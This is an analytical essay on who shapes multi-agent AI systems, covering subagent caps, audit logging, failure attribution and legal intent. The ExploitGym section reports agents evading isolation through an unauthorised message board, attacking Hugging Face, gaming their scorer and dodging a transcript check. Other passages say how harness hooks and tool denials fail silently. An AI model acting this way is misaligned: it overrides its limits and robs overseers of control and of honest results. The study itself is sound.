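### Counting the line-ups

A line-up here means how many workers of each type the model starts, ignoring their order and what it tells them. At a depth of 1, the model picks a number of code readers, a number of library researchers and a number of testers, and the three numbers can add up to at most six. If we treat the unused places as a fourth number, the four always add up to exactly six. The number of ways to do this is

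(9 × 8 × 7) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 84

which includes starting no workers at all.

If the firm raised the depth to 2 and kept the limit of six workers in total, the workers on the first layer could start workers of their own. A first-layer worker and any workers it starts form a group. There are 3 possible groups of one worker, one for each type, and 3 × 3 = 9 groups of two. For groups of three, four, five and six, the counts are 18, 30, 45 and 63. A line-up is any collection of groups with at most six workers in total. Three workers, for example, can form 55 line-ups: 10 with all three on the first layer, 9 × 3 = 27 with a group of two and one worker alone, and 18 with a single group of three.

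| Workers started | Line-ups at depth 1 | Line-ups at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 55 |
| 4 | 15 | 198 |
| 5 | 21 | 651 |
| 6 | 28 | 2,083 |
| Total | 84 | 3,006 |

One extra layer multiplies the line-ups by almost 36 without adding a single worker.

In Claude Code, the allowlist of types restricts only what the main agent may start, so even 3,006 would be too low unless the firm also blocked Anthropic's built-in types in its general settings. If three of those types remained available on the second layer, the same method would give 18,348 line-ups.

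### What a delegation message adds

Information theory uses bits to measure choices as different as a line-up and a paragraph of instructions. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of 84 equally likely line-ups takes log₂ 84, or about 6.4 bits. Picking one of 3,006 equally likely line-ups takes about 11.6 bits.

The firm's cap of six workers decided less than that. A cap of 20, with the same three types, would have allowed 1,771 line-ups, or 10.8 bits. Setting the cap at six instead of 20 therefore removed about 4.4 bits of choice from the model.

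A 200-word delegation message has about 1,000 characters. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951, by having people guess the next letter of a text, that English carries roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. At about one bit per character, the message would carry about 1,000 bits, and the three messages in the audit would together carry about 3,000. This is a rough illustration, not a measurement of any real message.

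Counting bits also overstates how much the message decides, because the orchestrator could have given the same instruction in many different wordings, and the choice between them uses up bits without changing what the worker does. Much of the rest may be predictable from the user's request. But even if only one bit in 50 makes a difference to the worker, that leaves 20 bits per message, about three times as many as the line-up. The line-up could carry at most 6.4 bits, and it would carry fewer if the model nearly always started one worker of each type instead of choosing evenly among the 84 options.

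### Caps on size and caps on powers

However, bits don't measure importance. The supplier cared whether the job in the tester's message included the supplier's own server, which is about one bit among a thousand. The firm could have prevented the login with an equally small decision. Deciding whether each of the three worker types gets a shell takes three yes-or-no answers, or at most three bits, and a tester without a shell could not have tried the password from one.

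Caps on size limit the depth, the number of workers and the budget, while caps on powers determine which tools a worker has, which machines it can reach and which credentials it can use. The 84 line-ups show how much a cap on size leaves open, but not what a cap on powers rules out.

A rule meant to deny a worker one power can remove others too. Anthropic warns that if a developer adds a single shell command, such as the one that pushes code to a shared repository, to a worker's denied tools, the harness removes the worker's entire shell. To block only that command, the developer must put the rule in the general settings, where it applies to the main conversation and every worker.

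In the audit, removing the shell would have kept the tester from running tests, because it needs to run commands to do so. A more targeted cap would have let the tester's commands reach only the user's own machines. The login would then have failed regardless of what the orchestrator wrote or how many workers it started.

The developer's claim to be the designer depends partly on which kind of caps they set. A developer who tightly restricts what workers can do may leave the composition entirely to the model and still decide most of what an outsider would care about. One who sets only numerical limits decides roughly how much the system can spend, but little about how the workers behave.

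The number of workers still affects harm somewhat. Six testers can try more passwords than one, and a person can read six transcripts in an afternoon but not 600.

### How firm the limits are

Some of the documented limits in Claude Code are closer to suggestions than to the binding caps the argument has assumed so far. The first two rows below describe the product as of 23 November 2026, and the others as of 25 October.

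| Limit | Value | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at one time | 20 by default | Sessions with ultracode on, resumed workers, forks that the user starts |
| Layers of workers | 3 by default | Nothing listed; a fork at the limit gets an error if it tries to spawn |
| Size guideline for workflows | Fewer than 10 workers by default, fewer than 5 on the Pro plan | Any prompt that calls for a different scale |
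| Large-workflow warning | More than 25 workers or 1.5 million projected tokens | Every run, since the warning doesn't pause anything |
| Workers at one time in a workflow | 16 by default | A setting that accepts values up to 256 |
| Items in one parallel call | 4,096 | Nothing listed; the harness rejects a longer list |
| Workers in one workflow run | 1,000 | Nothing listed, but each run has its own count |

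The harness sends the size guideline to the model as advice, and the model may depart from it, just as it may depart from the prompts that Anthropic rewrote after the fifty-worker episode. But the harness enforces the limit of 1,000 workers whatever the model writes. Because one worker lists the files, a single run of "audit-routes" could cover at most 999 of them.

Whoever sets a cap may also be unable to enforce it. According to Anthropic, organisations have no setting that disables only ultracode. An administrator can turn off workflows altogether, which also disables ultracode, but otherwise a user with access to ultracode can lift the limit of 20 by typing one command. If 40 workers then run at once, the administrator's limit does not explain the size of the group.

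Resumption is a subtler exception. Claude can send a finished worker a follow-up, and the worker carries on with its full history. Claude does this with a messaging tool, not the Agent tool that starts new workers. If the audit firm enforced its limit of six by counting calls to the Agent tool, it would miss every resumption. The orchestrator could then give six workers twenty jobs between them, and the count of line-ups would still be 84.

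Caps on powers can fail more quietly. Anthropic documents several ways in which a restriction can sit in a worker's file and do nothing:

- The harness ignores a field name it doesn't recognise and reports no error, so a developer who misspells the field for denied tools has denied nothing.
- It ignores hooks and permission modes in the definitions of workers that come with a plugin.
- It skips the hooks in a project's worker files until someone marks the folder as trusted, though the workers themselves still run.
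- On macOS and Linux, if the hook's script lacks permission to execute, the hook fails and the command goes ahead.

A developer in one of these situations decided what the worker should be able to do and wrote it in a file. The file is good evidence of what the developer intended but poor evidence of what the worker could do. The argument that the developer designs the agent by setting limits therefore has to rest on the limits that were in force.

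### Runaway spawning

Anthropic says it limits each run to 1,000 workers to prevent runaway loops. In July it gave a similar reason for a cap on spawns per session, which it later removed. It did not describe an actual case or give the cost of one either time. The closest example is the fifty-worker episode, and Anthropic did not publish the cost of that either.

The two thresholds of the large-workflow warning allow a crude estimate of token use. A run that reached both at once would average 60,000 tokens per worker. At that rate, a run that hit the limit of 1,000 workers would use 60 million tokens and be 40 times the size that first triggers the warning. Workers with long tasks could use far more.

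Ordinary spawning has no such ceiling, so a runaway orchestrator could continue until the money ran out or somebody noticed.

Even the usage limit doesn't always end a run. If a subscriber's workflow reaches the plan's limit in an interactive session, it can wait for the limit to reset and then continue on its own. It can do this twice before the affected workers fail, if each reset comes within 24 hours and the subscriber hasn't turned the feature off. This is convenient, as Anthropic says, for someone who wants the run to finish, but it also lets a runaway loop resume spending after a reset.

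One large, deliberate use of subagents gives some idea of how much spawning can cost. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used nested subagents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. It estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits over six days. OpenAI supplied the credits free because the transcripts were from an incident there.

### The agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

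Caps on spawning apply when one agent starts another. During an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, many agents formed a working organisation without needing to start one another.

The evaluation used ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. From 7 July, OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents on its tasks, intending each to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them used a shared internal service as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the group got into parts of its systems.

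Researchers launched these agents in sets for OpenAI's evaluation runs; the agents were not created by other agents. Many of the late joiners belonged to sets launched on 10 and 11 July. But other agents did give them work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, around a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their assignments on. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents acted as recruiters, and the group developed conventions for putting work on hold, vetoing it and marking who owned it.

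OpenAI decided which agents existed and gave each its original task. The agents made the later assignments and set the routes by which results travelled. They composed a good deal of the system without spawning any agents, so the usual caps would not have registered it. Work passed down through several layers, but this would not have broken even a depth limit of zero. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, with no links between them, but 1,200 agents have 719,400 possible pairs.

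Nobody had set the group's aim, either. Many of the tasks were impossible, and according to METR the agents joined forces mainly to trick the software that scored them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how this scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. METR also says that much of the effort went into evading a check of the agents' transcripts that OpenAI wasn't running. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

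METR's findings come with unusual caveats. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. More seriously, instances of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and that model also ran about 5% of the agents involved. An internal research model ran nearly all the others. METR caught errors in this analysis, expects that it missed more, and can't rule out that the model misled it. The broad numbers are probably sound, since METR traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, but its accounts of why particular agents acted as they did deserve more doubt.

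The incident also makes it harder to separate size from powers. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Some agents, for instance, risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that gave the others information. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. A large enough group with enough time may therefore gain abilities that are not on any tool list, and a cap on its size can then limit its powers too.

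Training probably contributed too. OpenAI trains its frontier models to delegate to subagents and exchange information with them when they have an official collaboration tool. OpenAI believes this habit generalised, so agents in training began to improvise channels even when the tool was off, and training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, while the more serious kind rose sharply. That fits the explanation, but a comparison with a model trained without the collaboration tool would be much better evidence.

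### Whether failed isolation is a design fault

OpenAI did not design the organisation that its agents formed, because it had meant them to have no contact. One could still blame the design of the environment for making contact possible. One could also argue that, just as a burglary doesn't show that a house had bad locks, the contact doesn't show that the environment was badly designed.

Whether the comparison with a burglary is reasonable depends on the barrier. OpenAI had placed the agents behind "controls designed to isolate them from the internet" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026), and the agents got past them by exploiting a then-unknown flaw in another company's software. The comparison is reasonable there, at least for the flaw itself. OpenAI describes the messages between agents only as going through unauthorised channels.

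That difference in wording matches the facts. The service that became a message board existed to supply software packages, partly so that agents would not have to contact outside sources directly. Agents first left notes for each other there in May, using credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing packages and exploiting no vulnerability. The July board also required only the permissions needed to install packages. METR understands that the service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI had intended the agents to be isolated from one another, but at this point nothing in the software enforced that isolation, which is a design fault in the ordinary sense.

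Some people at OpenAI had also already seen this fault. An internal team noticed activity on a message board in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to connect an ExploitGym run with an improvised board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI replaced it, tightened access and let the evaluations resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that time that the board existed or understand what the communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

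A developer who sees a system fail and then puts it back into use can no longer call that failure unforeseeable, even though they did not design it. In OpenAI's case, the person who saw the failure and the person who restored the system seem to have been different people. That makes it hard to say what the company expected, which is a separate question from any legal consequences.

Several other conditions were deliberate. OpenAI launched the agents in very large numbers, gave some of them budgets far beyond those in its products, and switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It did not mean to set impossible tasks, but 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Together these decisions made a collective of agents much more likely, though none of them was a decision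 to build one. The same difficulty arises when a vendor, a plugin author and a user each choose one setting.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the technical findings, says that the company regarded the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Some of OpenAI's later tests support that view. When the models ran with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold. The tests were preliminary, and although the tasks stayed the same, the harness and instructions changed together, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown. But if even part of the drop came from the instructions, a paragraph telling agents to stay within bounds shaped them more than many of the numbers a developer can set.

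## How to test whose choices shaped a composition

Each of the four claims to authorship depends partly on what would have happened if somebody had chosen differently. People who credit the developer think different caps would have produced a different agent, while people who credit the model think a different model would have composed something else under the same caps. A single run can't show either, but experiments can, and good records of failed runs can help.

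### A causal test of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more or less sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

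Their smallest example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and goes left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. An ordinary causal diagram of this looks as follows:

mouse's choice → mouse's position → cheese or no cheese

Going right wins the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with a probability of 0.3. But the diagram would be the same for a clockwork mouse that always turns right. To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer for the mechanisms behind the variables, which here are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. An experimenter changes one mechanism, gives the mouse a chance to learn about it, and checks whether the decision rule changes too. If the cheese is now usually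 on the left, a live mouse learns to go left, which puts these arrows in the diagram:

slipperiness of the ice → decision rule ← usual place of the cheese

The clockwork mouse has no such arrows. When a model may spawn workers, the corresponding chain runs from the composition to the workers' reports to the quality of the answer. The test is whether the rule that produces compositions changes when, for example, workers become less reliable.

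The developer's settings fail this test on their own. A file that caps the workers at six will still cap them at six even if they start returning nonsense. Kenton and colleagues describe a thermostat with the same problem. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. By the same reasoning, Claude Code's depth limit would pass if we counted it together with the people at Anthropic who kept revising it in the summer of 2026.

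*Discovering Agents* treats reinforcement learning the same way. It counts the training process as an agent, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but generally not the finished policy, because it is frozen. That would favour the trainer over the running model as the designer.

A language model is a harder case than a frozen policy. One reason given for counting humans as agents is that they can learn about changed consequences in plain words, and so can an orchestrator. An experimenter could tell it that each worker costs $50, or that workers get a third of their facts wrong, and see whether it starts fewer. As a control, the experimenter could add that the user will receive the same prepared answer whatever the workers report. An orchestrator that delegates to improve the answer should then stop adjusting to the error rate. If it still adjusts, either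 it is reacting to the wording or good reports have become a goal in themselves. The second explanation is plausible for a model like Kimi K2.5, whose training for a time rewarded finished subtasks.

Passing the test is weak evidence of responsibility. The firm in the audit example would pass, because it would almost certainly have restricted the shell if someone had told it in advance that the tester would try stray passwords on a supplier's machine. This shows that the firm responds to information about consequences, but not that it had the information or ought to have looked for it. A careless firm would pass as easily as a careful one. The firm, the trainer and the orchestrator can also all pass at once, since the test doesn't divide agency among them.

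The result also depends on which variables the investigator puts in the diagram. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the diagram omits a decision but includes its direct effects, their procedure will label those effects as decisions. When a human and a robot assistant share a goal, the procedure also assigns all their decisions to one agent, which they acknowledge is wrong. An orchestrator and its workers usually share a goal too, so the procedure might treat them as one agent.

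*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure can find an agent in a model that includes the mechanisms but none in essentially the same model without them. It proposes a continuous measure instead of a yes-or-no answer. This also seems more useful for orchestrators, since one orchestrator may sharply cut its number of workers when they become unreliable while another barely reacts.

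### Varying the caps and the model separately

To separate the developer's contribution from the model's, an experimenter can give the same request to two models under two cap settings, and run each combination many times. Suppose the average numbers of workers came out like this (the figures are invented):

| | Cap of 6 workers | Cap of 20 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 3 |
| Model B | 6 | 14 |

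Model A starts three workers under either cap, while model B starts eight more when the cap is raised. Switching from model A to model B adds three workers under the low cap and 11 under the high one. The effect of the cap depends on the model, so no single percentage describes the developer's share. This is probably common with spawning, since a cap mainly affects models that would otherwise exceed it.

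The repeated runs matter because a model's choices vary by chance. If model B's count under the higher cap ranged from 9 to 19, a comparison of two single runs could easily mislead.

The number of workers is easiest to compare. To compare roles, the experimenter could have people sort delegation messages by the job each one assigns, without telling them which model wrote which message. To compare results, the experimenter could replace the supplier's server with a dummy and count the runs in which a worker logs in to it. The experimenter should vary limits on what workers can do as well as on how many there are, and should test limits the model is told about separately from those the harness enforces silently. A model told it can have 20 workers may plan for 20 even if the harness stops it at six.

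To isolate the trainer's contribution, an experimenter would need two versions of the same model, one trained in delegation and one not, and usually only the trainer has both. Comparing two companies' models wouldn't isolate it, because they differ in far more than that training.

Published work supplies parts of this comparison, though none of the following studies separates the effect of caps from that of models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines how agents that estimate probabilities fail under different arrangements. When agents criticised each other's views, the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority. When agents worked in sequence, the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. The study concludes that predicting a configuration's most likely failure from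 its specification alone "appears feasible" at the resolution of its experiment. If that holds up, the arrangement shapes the result a good deal, which supports treating whoever chose the arrangement as the designer. When a developer permits spawning, that is often the model.

*MASIF* (2026) shows how hard it is to get such an answer from data collected for another purpose. It counts "implicit failures" in 1,828 runs across nine pairings of a multi-agent system with a test. Magentic-One, a team of agents from Microsoft, had 383 in 165 runs on GAIA, a test of real-world questions, or about 2.3 per run. ChatDev had one in 42 runs on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Both systems ran on GPT-4o, so the choice of model doesn't explain the gap. The arrangement of agents might explain it, but so might the questions, because both differed between the two cases.

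### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Engineers ask whose choices mattered for a more practical reason, to find out what to fix. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into problems of system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the result. A count of "system design" failures doesn't measure what developers contributed, because that group includes agents disobeying their task specification and repeating steps, which are things that models do.

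MAST is also an imperfect fit for spawned workers. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), its categories come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some categories, such as loss of conversation history, depend on a shared process, so they don't arise when each agent has its own context, as most workers in Claude Code do. The paper's newer taxonomy includes failures specific to delegation, such as "scope distortion" and "delegation without integration". However, it covers agents that act for separate principals, and an orchestrator's workers normally all serve one user.

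Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried to locate the fault in individual runs. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. People designed one of these systems, the five-agent Magentic-One, by hand. A program called CaptainAgent generated the other 126, giving the agents in each team names, instructions and tools to suit one question. The dataset keeps only the final team for each question, so nobody can use it to see how much the teams would vary if CaptainAgent ran again.

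They call a mistake a decisive error if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to follow from the correction, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several, they blame the earliest. Three experts read the logs and applied this definition, which took them 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

Language models did worse. The best automated methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On CaptainAgent's teams, whose runs had at most ten steps, a model that read the whole log at once found the step less often than random guessing would. On Magentic-One's longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero. These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, and current models may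 well do better. Even the older models could identify which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures overall, so the methods were more useful for finding a weak component than for explaining a particular run.

We can't tell from comparing the two kinds of team whether a composition is harder to investigate when a machine chose it. When given the correct answer to the question, the whole-log method named the right agent in 54% of the generated teams' failures and 55% of Magentic-One's. But random guessing would have succeeded 29% of the time on the generated teams and only 12% on Magentic-One, and Magentic-One's runs were much longer.

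Later datasets have better labels, but people and models still disagree about who is at fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), *ReCast* (2026) and *Repair or Resample?* (2026) each report how much their labellers agreed at first. The alpha in the table measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Study | Who labelled | What they labelled | Initial agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
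| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Three people | Responsible agent; decisive step | Alpha of 0.72 for the agent, 0.64 for the step |
| *ReCast* | Three language models | Root-cause step | Unanimous in 766 of 1,496 failures; two of three in 346 |
| *Repair or Resample?* | Three people, then a fourth | Every type of fault, the main type and its location | All three matched the final label in 187 of 536 cases; none did in 100 |

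The figures for *Repair or Resample?* are low partly because its labellers had to get so much right at once. Even so, the fourth person overturned 16 judgements that the first three had all agreed on. People may also miss different things. Two people checked 45 of the runs in *MASIF* and found 21 implicit failures that the judging model had missed, but only five were on both people's lists.

All this work also uses "responsible" in a narrow sense. In *ReCast*, for instance, the responsible agent is whichever agent acted at the root-cause step. Such a label can't apply to a developer, a trainer or a user, because none of them takes a step in the log. In Who&When it also can't apply to CaptainAgent, the program that assembled the team, unless the investigator counts that program as a team member.

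In the audit example, suppose we count the unauthorised login as the failure. Stopping the tester before it tried the password would have prevented it. A delegation message that kept the tester to the user's own code probably would have too. Zhang and colleagues would blame the message, because it came first. But if the log began a day earlier, when the firm granted an unrestricted shell, by the same rule they would blame the firm, provided we regard the grant as a mistake. If the log went back to training, the blame might move again. Choosing the earliest fault is sensible for debugging, where it is often the best one to fix, but as a test of authorship the result depends on where the log starts.

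Reruns would give better evidence than labellers' guesses. An investigator could restore the run to the moment before the tester started, rewrite the tester's message and let the run continue 20 times, then repeat this with the original message and a restricted shell. Either change alone might reduce the logins to zero, in which case the message and the shell would each account for all of the harm and their contributions would add up to 200%.

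### Shares of accountability along a chain

Some researchers nevertheless want shares that add up to one. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes a formula for chains in which one agent delegates to another, which delegates further. Each handover has a delegation degree between 0 and 1. At 0 the receiving agent only makes recommendations, and at 1 it acts without review. If α₁ is the degree of the first handover, α₂ that of the second and so on, then the accountability weight of agent j is

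wⱼ = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ) × (1 − αⱼ₊₁)

and the last agent's weight is the product of all the degrees. An agent thus passes on part of what it received and answers for the rest.

If an orchestrator hands a task to a worker with degree 0.9, and that worker hands it to a second worker with degree 0.5, the first worker's weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45 and the second's is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The weights add up to 0.9, although Sun claims to prove that they always sum to one. Each weight except the last is the difference between two successive products of the degrees, so the sum reduces to the first degree, α₁, where Sun's proof has a 1. The missing 0.1 is the authority that the orchestrator kept, and the formula gives the orchestrator no weight.

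Sun notices the problem in an appendix, but only for a chain with one worker, and sets that worker's weight to 1. This makes matters worse. A lone worker with a degree of 0.9 now bears all the accountability, but its weight falls to 0.9 if we add a second worker to whom it delegates nothing. A weight of 1 also exceeds Sun's own upper bound of 0.9 for a single worker. In the audit example, where the depth is 1, the tester would bear all the accountability, with none left for the orchestrator that pointed it at the supplier's server.

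A simple repair is to give the missing 1 − α₁ to whoever started the chain. The shares in the example then become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. But an orchestrator that delegates with a degree of 1 still gets no share, and the same would be true of a firm or user placed at the top of the chain. This rule therefore lets whoever starts the chain avoid accountability by no longer supervising.

Sun suggests that after an incident the weights would show which agent had the largest share of responsibility. But the degrees describe how much authority was delegated, not how it was used, so the tester's share would be the same whether it ignored a careful message or obeyed a reckless one. It is also unclear what a degree of 0.9 would mean for a login. Sun describes partial delegation as blending the agent's action with a baseline action, which makes sense for the proportions of an investment portfolio, but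 a worker either tries a password or doesn't.

Sun has not yet reported any experiments. One planned test would generate 10,000 random chains of two to five agents and check that no weight exceeds the bound. That range excludes the one-worker case, so the test would miss the contradiction there. It also would not show whether the shares match anyone's considered judgement about a real failure.

The chain contains only agents, so an accountability weight of 0.45 on a worker doesn't identify a person or company the supplier can bill. To find one, an investigator needs to know who configured the worker, who gave it the task and who approved what.

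### Records that let someone trace a spawn

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that an auditor can reach a defensible verdict only if the record lets them reconstruct the action and its context, decide whether it complied with a stated policy, follow the chain of responsibility, and trust that nobody has altered the evidence. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. In one of their examples, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service. The log records B's call but not that A started the task, so the auditor can't tell why B made the call.

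They also prove that if a policy depends on a certain field, and none of the relevant log entries contains that field, no one can tell from the log whether the system complied, however many events it records. For example, suppose a firm using OpenAI's programming interface forbids its orchestrator to tell workers to contact outside machines. The spawn record that the firm's application receives contains the delegation message only in encrypted form, so the firm can't check its rule from that record.

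To trace the audit example's login beyond the tester, the record would need at least:

- the identity of the instance that started or resumed each worker, with the full delegation message;
- the worker definition that the harness actually used, since two definitions can share a name;
- the tools, caps and permission rules in force at the time, with their sources;
- any approval, who gave it, and what the harness had shown them;
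- the versions of the model and the harness.

The record should also include refused and repeated attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that rewrites an email after the first version fails a policy check, then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent passed the check the first time or tried to get round it.

The record needs protection from tampering because the firm that keeps it may also be the one under suspicion. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels, from entries that anyone can change unnoticed to entries with digital signatures that outsiders can verify. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, far less than the time a model takes to write a delegation message.

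A record like this would let an investigator find the orchestrator's message, the firm's unrestricted shell and the user's approval, if there was one. It would not show the trainer's contribution directly, because training leaves no entries in a run's log. The closest entry is the model's version number, which lets an investigator give the same request and settings to another version and see whether it also sends a tester to the supplier's server.

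## Rules that turn on purpose or intent

Some legal rules depend on a person's state of mind. A full record of the audit run would show that the tester used the supplier's password and that the firm had given it an unrestricted shell, but it would show much less about what anyone at the firm had in mind. To apply these rules, a prosecutor doesn't need to know who composed the three workers, only whether some person had the required state of mind about the login.

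### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

Most serious crimes require both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to generative AI, society typically reserves criminal punishment for deliberate conduct because the penalties can be severe.

The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have borrowed from, defines four levels of fault. Someone causes a result *purposely* if causing it is their conscious aim, and *knowingly* if they are practically certain that it will follow, whether or not they want it. They cause it *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* if they should have noticed the risk but didn't.

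The audit example can be told with three different firms. The caps, the delegation messages and the login are the same each time.

- One firm wanted such access. Its managers left the tester's shell unrestricted because clients like to see inside their suppliers' machines and asking permission is slow.
- Another firm knew it was likely. Its managers didn't want break-ins, but in trials against a dummy server a worker had logged in with a stray password in 30 runs out of 100.
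- The last firm never considered it.

The firm that knew is the hardest to place. At 30%, it was far from practically certain that any particular audit would end in a login. But if its customers ran 20 similar audits and each carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one login would be

1 − 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.999

so the firm could be practically certain that it would happen to somebody. It is doubtful that this counts as knowledge. A company that builds enough tower blocks can be nearly sure that a worker will die on one of its sites, yet few people would say that it knowingly kills. Recklessness describes the firm better, provided the risk was unjustifiable. It would be difficult to justify here, since the firm could have restricted the tester to the client's own machines.

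Criminal law doesn't usually require anyone to have foreseen the details. A person who fires into a crowd intending to kill is guilty of murder without having picked a victim. Similarly, the firm that wanted access need not have imagined this supplier or this configuration file. But the person or firm must have intended the kind of thing that the rule forbids. Granting a spawning permission is good evidence that a developer intended the model to compose workers, but composing workers isn't an offence. So even if the developer did design the agent, that doesn't prove the developer intended the break-in.

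### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends for it, as specified in the instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation. The term therefore depends on these documents more than on anyone's state of mind. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name, which in the example is the audit firm.

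Under this definition, all three firms have the same intended purpose if they published the same documents. If the firm that wanted access left that aim out of its brochure, its intended purpose would still be checking customers' code. A firm without that aim could change its intended purpose by advertising that its product "tests how exposed your suppliers are".

A permission to spawn workers describes a way of working, so the purpose, in this sense, has to come from the product's documents. A code auditor's documents more or less supply one, but a general assistant's may contain hardly anything about purpose. This can matter because many of the Act's high-risk categories, such as selecting job applicants, depend on what a system is intended to be used for. Suppose a manager asks a general assistant to help staff a project, and the orchestrator starts a worker to rank the people who have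 applied. The delegation message states the worker's purpose precisely, but the model that wrote it isn't a provider, and the provider's documents never mentioned recruitment. If the manager had asked for the ranking, Article 25 might make the manager's company a provider, because it had changed the system's purpose. When the model generates the ranking task without being asked, it is hard to identify anyone who changed the purpose.

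The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This test is objective, so it doesn't help the firm that it never considered break-ins. How the test applies to spawned workers depends on what counts as a system. If the orchestrator and its workers are separate AI systems, a badly judged delegation message could lead to foreseeable misuse. If they are one system, the login looks more like a risk of ordinary use. The Act has no separate category for AI agents that would settle which sort of risk this is. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage both sorts, but a code auditor probably isn't high-risk.

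Some of the Act's bans apply without proof of intent. Article 5 prohibits manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Suppose several workers, each with a harmless-looking task, together pressured a confused customer into a ruinous contract. The provider could not defend itself merely by showing that it didn't intend this. Intent is, however, one of the factors that authorities weigh when they set a fine.

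None of the bans covers the login. European prosecutors would use national hacking laws instead. The 2013 EU directive behind those laws requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access only when it is intentional.

### Intentional access in US computer-crime law

The main US hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It prohibits seven categories of conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*. The category closest to the audit is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information, and a list of directories probably counts as information. This offence originally required only that a person act "knowingly". Congress changed the word to "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude people who get into a computer by mistake or carelessness.

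The Justice Department's policy is demanding too. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that prosecutors must be prepared to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. When the tester logged in, nobody at the three firms knew it was doing so. The firm that wanted access had at least planned for it and knew no supplier would have agreed, but the firm that knew the odds had no comparable plan.

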